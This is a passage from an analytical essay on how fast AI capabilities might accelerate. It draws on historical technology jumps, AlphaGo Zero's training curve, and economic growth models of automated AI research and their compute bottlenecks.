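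Engineers may also be able to exploit a good design much faster than evolution could. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that even rats may have all the basic principles of human intelligence. To enlarge the brain, evolution had to improve its blood supply and protect it from cancer, whereas an engineer could change one number and buy more chips.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The rise of humans is a single case, but technology offers many. The research group AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in technology and offered $50 to $500 for good examples, Discover reported. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine raised it by 120 units at once, that would be a jump of about 120 years.

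Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the results for 38 trends. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear earlier trend. Five more produced clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and another 48 departed from trends too short or irregular for anyone to be sure. Three of the clearest cases show how large a jump can be:

| Event | Measure | Before | After | Years of progress at once |
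|---|---|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | about 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with TNT | 2 | 4,500 | about 6,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | about 500 |

The sizes of the two Atlantic jumps come from the project's main page, AI Impacts (2015), and the size of the nuclear jump comes from Grace (2015). A simple calculation checks the nuclear figure. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over the previous thousand years, and at that pace, going from 2 to 4,500 would take log₄(4,500/2) ≈ 5.6 thousand years.

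Nuclear weapons are the best example of a hidden principle with enormous effects. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A participant in the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people credit physics too much for the suddenness and forget the work of scaling up uranium and plutonium production, though another disagrees. Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure, because nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to get a given amount of explosive power.

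The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in a different way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, they beat the fastest liners by a factor of four. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. A jump in AI might be just as foreseeable if a new kind of AI were improving steadily in the laboratory while LLMs still held all the records.

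Many of the jumps mattered little. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but demand was never high enough to fill it. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin produced none in syphilis figures, and AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend.

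About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. The average chance of such a jump was 0.1% per trend per year, or about 2.5% over 25 years, the longest time in Byrnes's forecast. But AI can progress as much in a year as other technologies did in decades, so it may make more sense to measure jumps against progress rather than time. Large jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in these trends. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so these figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology.

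The study therefore supports a starting estimate of between a few per cent and one in seven for a jump of this size. Smaller jumps are more common. About 53% of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, if the unclear cases are counted. A smaller jump would still matter in AI, where even five years of progress arriving at once would be alarming.

AI may also be more prone to jumps than most technologies. Ngo points out that chips keep getting cheaper, and a new idea may help more when there is more computing power to apply it to. In that case, the later people find the idea, the bigger the jump will be.

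A jump is often the start of faster progress. Growth changed pace sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are an example. Physicists thought that theory ruled out superconductivity at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A related material worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

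### Chess and Go

AlphaGo Zero is the precedent most like the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, because it learned in a new way, without human examples. Its neural network began by playing at random. A search procedure used the network to look ahead and choose moves, and the network then learned to predict those moves and the winner of each game. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had needed months of training and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

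Elo ratings measure its progress. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

By Greenblatt's reading of the training graph, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose from about 2,400 to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of training. A gap of 1,600 points means the later version would lose about one game in 10,000 to the earlier one. The best human, Ke Jie, was rated about 3,700 at the time, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*.

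Going from 15 to 40 hours takes only 2.7 times as much compute. Greenblatt estimated that the rise was worth about 1.9 standard deviations of human Go ability. At face value, each standard deviation took about 1.7 times as much compute as the last.

He thinks this makes progress look too easy. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a network late in training, which can improve its performance quickly. They also choose a network large enough for the final level of play, although a smaller one could have reached 2400 with less compute. The minimum compute needed to reach 2400 is therefore further below the minimum needed to reach 4000 than one training run suggests. DeepMind's longer run supports this. Its larger network trained for 40 days, using more than 13 times the compute of the three-day version, and reached almost 5,200, less than 1,200 points higher. The gain was at most about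 1,100 points for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with a rate of about 3,800 between hours 15 and 40, though this may be only because gains get harder at the top.

After allowing for this, Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times more compute. He placed the skilled human 2 standard deviations above the median player and the superhuman one 7.5 above it, so the gap is 5.5. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he bases his much lower estimate for LLMs partly on exams, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the compute, once better algorithms count too. The estimates imply very different costs:

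| Basis of estimate | Compute for each standard deviation | Compute for all 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, hours 15 to 40 at face value | 1.7 times | 17 times |
| AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt's adjusted estimate | 1.9 to 2.8 times | 30 to 300 times |
| LLMs, at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase | 6.8 times | 38,000 times |

It is unclear which row would apply to a brain-like AI. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can test strategies in millions of perfectly simulated games. Medical research offers nothing similar. AlphaGo Zero also looks ahead during play, and Greenblatt thinks that without this lookahead, its gains might be closer to those of LLMs.

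### One training run and a whole field

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to the strongest play in history in 40 days, but Go programs as a whole took much longer to pass human players. *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* says they took 18 years to go from weaker than children to better than anyone, although they went from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion in the last six months of that period. Chess programs took about three decades to go from beating amateurs in tournaments to beating the world champion in 1997. Progress in chess was so smooth that Grace found a point only four years ahead of the trend eye-catching.

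The two timescales differ because every training run starts from nothing and quickly repeats what older systems could already do. A new LLM also goes from random text to expert answers in a few months, and nobody considers this a takeoff. The effect on the world depends on how much better the finished system is than the best one before it. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the earlier AlphaGo Master at about 4,800 points, so the 40-day run advanced the field by only about 400. That is still a big improvement, with an expected score of 91% against Master, but it is far smaller than a rise from zero.

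The bigger jump for the field came two years earlier. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in October 2015, was rated about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, an older program. Part of the difference came from hardware, since AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics chips. It also learned from human games before it improved through self-play, which supports Greenblatt's view that a mixture of imitation and a new method would arrive before the new method alone.

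In chess, the self-taught program came even later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and became superhuman within 24 hours. By then, experts had been refining ordinary chess programs for decades, and the best were rated about 600 points above the top human, Magnus Carlsen. Researchers might likewise work out the brain's algorithm when the world already has superhuman AI.

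A rise in ability within one training run would be a sudden jump for the world if no other AI was close and the developers already had enough chips to go well past the human level. If returns were like those in Go, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman would take 300 times as much compute. Starting from Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP for human-level ability, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4's training used. Starting from the central estimate for a human lifetime, 6 × 10²³, it comes to 1.8 × 10²⁶, about a fifth of the total for GPT-6 Astra. In either case, a large AI company could make the jump in a single run with chips it already had. If returns were like those of LLMs, the central estimate would lead to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 24 times Astra's total. The company would then need more chips or better algorithms, and its own AI systems might do much of the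 work of finding the algorithms.

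## When AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

Recursive self-improvement speeds up only if each improvement helps enough with the next. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as a series of premises, so that a critic has to say which premise is false. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

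1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each of Chalmers's premises assumes that nothing, such as a war or a ban, gets in the way. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

The explosion comes from the third premise, that each system designs a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers of the first.

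AI that improves AI can keep accelerating only if every gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose instead that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is still better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

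Chalmers replies that small differences in ability often lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing worked when the field was almost empty, so the example is weak evidence about a mature technology. Chalmers also has two better replies. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and even if the gains in intelligence fade, systems that also think much faster would have some of the same effects.

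Intelligence is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed scale on which one system is 10% more intelligent than another. Chalmers points out that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Similarly, economists who study the question mostly measure how much computing an AI needs for a given result, which researchers can at least estimate.

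### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and it doubles when a new version does the same work with half the computing. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. E is the amount of research labour, with AI workers converted into an equivalent number of human researchers.

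The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

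growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a research team of fixed size improves its software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles in quality.

A company that relies on people must therefore keep hiring to maintain its growth rate. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, it needs about 2.4 times as many researchers after each doubling of A. Once AI does all the research, the extra workers come from the software itself. If A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing, so the same chips can run twice as many. In symbols, E = kA, where k depends on the stock of chips. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

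growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI does all the work and the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Economists call the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Researchers can use the same ratio to estimate r from history. When research labour and software quality have both grown at steady rates, r is the number of times quality doubled for each doubling of labour. For example, if the number of researchers doubled every year and software quality doubled every eight months, r would be 1.5.

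The substitution E = kA is exact only when better software makes AI workers cheaper. If it makes them more capable instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that research labour still rises in proportion, an assumption they call questionable. Ord therefore thinks the equation describes a labour explosion, with ever more workers of the same ability, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower limit, because the AI workers could also make their successors smarter whenever that helped more.

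### Ideas that get harder to find

Some early arguments for an explosion left out β. Chalmers quotes one that Yudkowsky published in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, their speed doubles after two years, then after one more calendar year, then after six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. This is the case in the growth equation where λ is 1 and β is 0, so discoveries never get harder.

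*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives several examples of other fields in which research productivity has instead fallen. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each researcher's contribution to that pace fell by a factor of 18.

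These examples show that β is above zero, but that alone is not enough to prevent an explosion. Over 43 years, the chip industry kept up its pace by increasing its research effort about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while hardware capacity doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, even though this is one of the best-known cases of ideas becoming harder to find. The figure counts spending on equipment as well as people, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. But if better chips had somehow supplied all of the extra research effort, progress would have accelerated.

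Thorstad's stronger objection is that the acceleration would have to last. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and its growth rate rose for much of that time. In 1960 a well-known model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers came to expect a peak of around 11 billion. Similarly, r could be above 1 in past data and still fall below 1 before software improves a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but say nobody knows how far away those limits are.

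### How fast the acceleration would be

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies it by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing needed for training. Nine doublings then take

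4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the initial pace takes about five weeks.

Small changes in the exponents give a completely different result. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last:

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.8 |
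| Time for 3 doublings | 10.5 months | 13.5 months | 15.6 months |
| Time for 6 doublings | 15 months | 27 months | 39 months |
| Time for 9 doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate after 9 doublings, compared with the start | 11 times | the same | 0.3 times |

For most of the first year, an outside observer would have trouble telling which column was right. In the left-hand column, the software improves 512-fold, or nine doublings, in 17 months, which would have taken about three and a half years at the original pace. Three of those doublings happen in about the last two months. If the equation continued to hold, infinitely many more would follow within another two months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

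The example also starts from today's pace, as if a company had no more research labour on the day it automated its research than on the day before. This omission might matter more than r. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Models in one test of AI research produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks with a limit of eight hours, so the company could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than existing ones.

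Suppose that automation increased effective research labour only tenfold, with λ at 0.8 and β at 1.0 as in the right-hand column. The growth rate would immediately rise by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, and then begin to fall. Nine doublings would take about 12 months, less time than in the accelerating example. When r is below 1, a burst of progress must fade, but it could still fit several years of progress into one. The burst could be much smaller if AI researchers had to wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips.

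Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI takes over AI research. They hold the computing for experiments constant and let research labour grow in proportion to software quality. They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time. A year of AI progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, half of which they attribute to better software and half to more computing. Software alone would therefore have to improve by more than about six years' worth of its usual gains to produce more than three years of total progress.

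### Estimates of the returns to research effort

The exponents in Chan and colleagues' example are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in each field, and results by earlier estimates of how quickly software had reduced the need for computing. They then used a statistical procedure to find values of λ and β that fitted both.

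Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. But the intervals that they considered 90% likely to contain the true value were wide, and only the one for language models lay entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published figures:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
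|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several | none given | 1–4 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did much to make r central to the debate. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research, and asked whether software would then improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To estimate r, they compared how quickly software quality had doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs had grown. Both are also among Chan's co-authors, so these papers are not independent assessments of the evidence.

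Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Counting only language papers, for example, misses computer vision research, which contributed a great deal to language models, including the idea behind a type of connection inside the Transformer. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average growth rate for the software in each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

They therefore tried another method, which measured research inputs by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing, instead of by papers, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Software efficiency in language models had grown at a rate of about 1.1 a year, on a scale where 0.69 means doubling every year. On the same scale, staff had grown at 0.85 and spending on computing at 1.3. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight, which makes the growth of research inputs about 1.15 and r slightly below 1. This calculation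 leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including it would raise the estimate of r.

All the estimates may also be too high. Software and computing grew together during the years they cover, and some software improvements help only in very large training runs. Researchers may therefore have credited better software with gains that depended on more chips. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips hardly grows, so r would be lower than in the past. Chan and colleagues raise this problem themselves, but they also mention omissions that would make the estimates too low. For instance, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's first phase of training, and a single outstanding AI researcher might achieve something that any number of mediocre ones could not.

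The worked example's λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They explain that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

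If that hope is justified, the conclusion that progress would accelerate still holds, but the acceleration would be slower. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is lowered to 1, β falls to 0.72, and progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of about 17. With λ at 0.7, it takes about 32 months. The software must also improve far more in that time, by a factor of about 4,000 when λ is 1 and more than 100,000 when λ is 0.7, so it is more likely to reach some limit first.

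### Efficiency and capability

A deeper problem is that the equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli argues that if research labour is a single number, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

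Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of which have to be done. Efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform. Limits on either can stall progress.

Suppose that efficiency soars but people still have to do some of the tasks. Those tasks then hold up the rest, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli derives the most research that a staff of L people could produce with unlimited AI labour:

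ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, with 0 meaning not at all. At Tadepalli's preferred value of σ, 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine-tenths. If σ were 0, the increases would be twofold and tenfold. The maximum increase grows steeply as the last human tasks disappear, but it stays finite while any remain.

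Now suppose AI learns to do more and more tasks but gets no cheaper to run. The company has to split the same chips among more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. It has in effect a fixed number of AI workers, and their progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find, just as it would for a fixed number of people.

A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both of these to be true:

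efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β] > 1

In these formulas, A stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. If η is 1, the efficiency returns equal r. Tadepalli keeps the older condition and adds another, so explosions are harder to get than in the simpler model. But AI only has to keep taking over the remaining tasks fast enough, without ever automating research completely.

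Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The computing AI needs for the same results has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely enough for acceleration.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. After working out how much research consists of tasks of each length, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work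 that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold. However, the estimate relies on only 15 test tasks longer than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research.

Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs varied across their plausible ranges:

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
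| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli rightly warns against reading the last figure as a 49% chance of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also leaves out one of the more worrying possibilities, that an AI much better than any human at choosing what to investigate might transform the research. The model counts such an AI only as a more efficient worker.

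A more reliable result is that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Learning how quickly efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

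Measurements of that rate vary widely. Tadepalli averages four of them, giving half the weight to a study of falling prices for running AI models. That study implies that software makes AI about 3.2 times cheaper each year, and used alone, it would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest measurement comes from MIT FutureTech's research on the origins of algorithmic progress. It counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which totaled 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. Used alone, it would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1.

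The low measurement gets only a sixth of the weight, but it may deserve more in a software intelligence explosion, when training runs could not keep growing. But the number of AI workers depends on how much the models cost to run, which the price study measures more directly. That study covers less than two years and only models that anyone can download, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

### If the system were brain-like

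All of these estimates come from existing kinds of AI. A brain-like AGI would change some of the numbers in fairly predictable ways, but nobody knows how it would affect the most important one.

If such a system were cheap to run, a company could start with more AI researchers. That would raise k in the growth equation without changing r, so progress would start faster but still slow down if r was below 1. Carlsmith's main estimates of the brain's processing differ by a factor of 10,000, so the size of this head start is very uncertain.

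A system that could learn any job as a person does would also remove most of the difficulty with capability, because few research tasks would be left that only people could do. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 7%, efficiency improved fast enough for an explosion but capability did not, so the share would rise only to 56% if capability were never a problem. Efficiency would still have to improve quickly after the system arrived, and being like a brain at the start doesn't guarantee that.

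A whole brain emulation of a good researcher would start with all of that person's skills. But Chalmers points out that people can't get beyond human intelligence just by improving the emulation method, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. They would have to modify the emulation or develop some other kind of AI. Chalmers argues that machine learning can be extended, because people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. A brain-like AGI also learns, which is a reason to expect some improvement after the first version, but not to expect any particular value of r.

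The crucial unknown is β, the rate at which further improvements would become harder to find. Byrnes's argument implies that it would be low at first, since researchers would have a new algorithm with its easy improvements still to come and a large neuroscience literature to draw on. Cannell's view of the brain suggests the opposite. If evolution has already made the brain close to as efficient as it can be, a good copy would start with its easy improvements used up. The difference is enormous. With λ at 0.8 and a first doubling in 4.5 months, the growth equation gives these times for nine doublings:

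| β | r | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 75 months |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 47 years |

λ might also change. If copies could directly pass on what they had learned, they would repeat less of each other's work. But a million copies of one mind might keep having the same ideas and duplicate more work. Nobody has measured either effect in a brain-like system.

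The closest thing to evidence is how much r varies among the fields researchers have studied, with central estimates ranging from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Returns seem to differ between kinds of software, with some above the threshold and others below it, so the estimate for language models is a poor guide to an algorithm that works differently. To estimate r for brain-like AGI, researchers would need a record of several successive improvements to one and of the effort each improvement took.

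## What could hold the acceleration back

The growth equation assumes that more AI researchers always produce more progress. In practice, they might run short of chips for experiments, depend on people for tasks AI can't do, get in each other's way, or have to wait for facts they can learn only from the outside world. Any of these could stop progress from accelerating even if r is above 1 and nobody is trying to slow it down. Some would hold back a brain-like system much less than they would LLMs.

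### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers rises quickly while the stock of chips stays about the same. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week. With ten times as many researchers, it might plan so carefully that 100 experiments teach it as much as 1,000 used to. Labour would then substitute for compute. But if every idea needs its own test, labour and compute are complements, and the extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

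Economists measure the difference with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which Tadepalli uses for research tasks. Research effort F depends on compute K and labour L:

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The halves give compute and labour equal weight, which keeps the example simple. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), and when σ is 0, F is whichever of K and L is smaller. If K and L both start at 1 and only L grows, research effort rises by these factors:

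| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, the condition for lasting acceleration is still r > 1. When σ is exactly 1, r must exceed a threshold of 1 divided by labour's weight. That threshold is 2 in this example, and would be 3 if compute had two-thirds of the weight, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider such a trend implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

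Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee rises by 2% in response, σ is 2. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

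Whitfill and Wu's other calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, a test that resembles them needs more compute, so they divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even though compute became cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million AI researchers with the same number of experiments would achieve no more than the existing staff. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion.

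Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The calculation that counts experiments therefore assumes, in effect, that the number of experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently.

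The acceleration depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them in place of each full-size test. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these methods. But a single such improvement would raise the number of experiments only once. To keep accelerating with σ below 1, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, or find improvements that need no tests at all.

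A brain-like system that took little compute to train would largely avoid this shortage at first. If one training run takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, as Byrnes guesses, the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra would be enough for 47,000 complete runs. If a run takes the central estimate for a human lifetime, it would be enough for about 1,600. The shortage could return if larger versions were much more capable, because the company would then build the largest version its chips allowed and could run few tests near that size.

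### Improvements that need large training runs

A fixed stock of chips could also limit how much a good idea helps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments behind MIT FutureTech's conclusion that most innovations had small effects. They started from an estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then replaced individual components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well.

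Most of the modern model's components made less than a twofold difference to its efficiency. Their benefits also overlapped, so the model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

Larger models explained most of the missing progress. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch to early Transformers. A better balance between model size and training text, recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues, multiplied that gain by 3.7. All the other changes in the analysis multiplied it by only 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

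The Transformer therefore became more valuable each year partly because training runs kept growing. If the number of chips stopped growing, this source of progress would mostly stop too. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how easily the usual measurements can hide this, using a series of ever-larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each word. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they have the same twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers at every size, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

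Ideas that work best at scale are also hard to recognise, because they may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests. A company with a million AI researchers could miss such an idea until someone paid for a large test.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and leading LLMs probably have more than 100,000 times as many, so the 2023 figures rely on a long extrapolation. The study also ends before reasoning models were developed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although the models cost more to run.

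These results make steady progress on fixed chips less likely but a sudden jump easier to imagine. Developers needed years to build enough chips to get the full benefit of the Transformer. If someone discovered a similar idea now, perhaps a brain-like learning algorithm, the chips would already exist. If that algorithm worked just as well on a small computer, as Byrnes expects, a fixed stock of chips would limit it even less.

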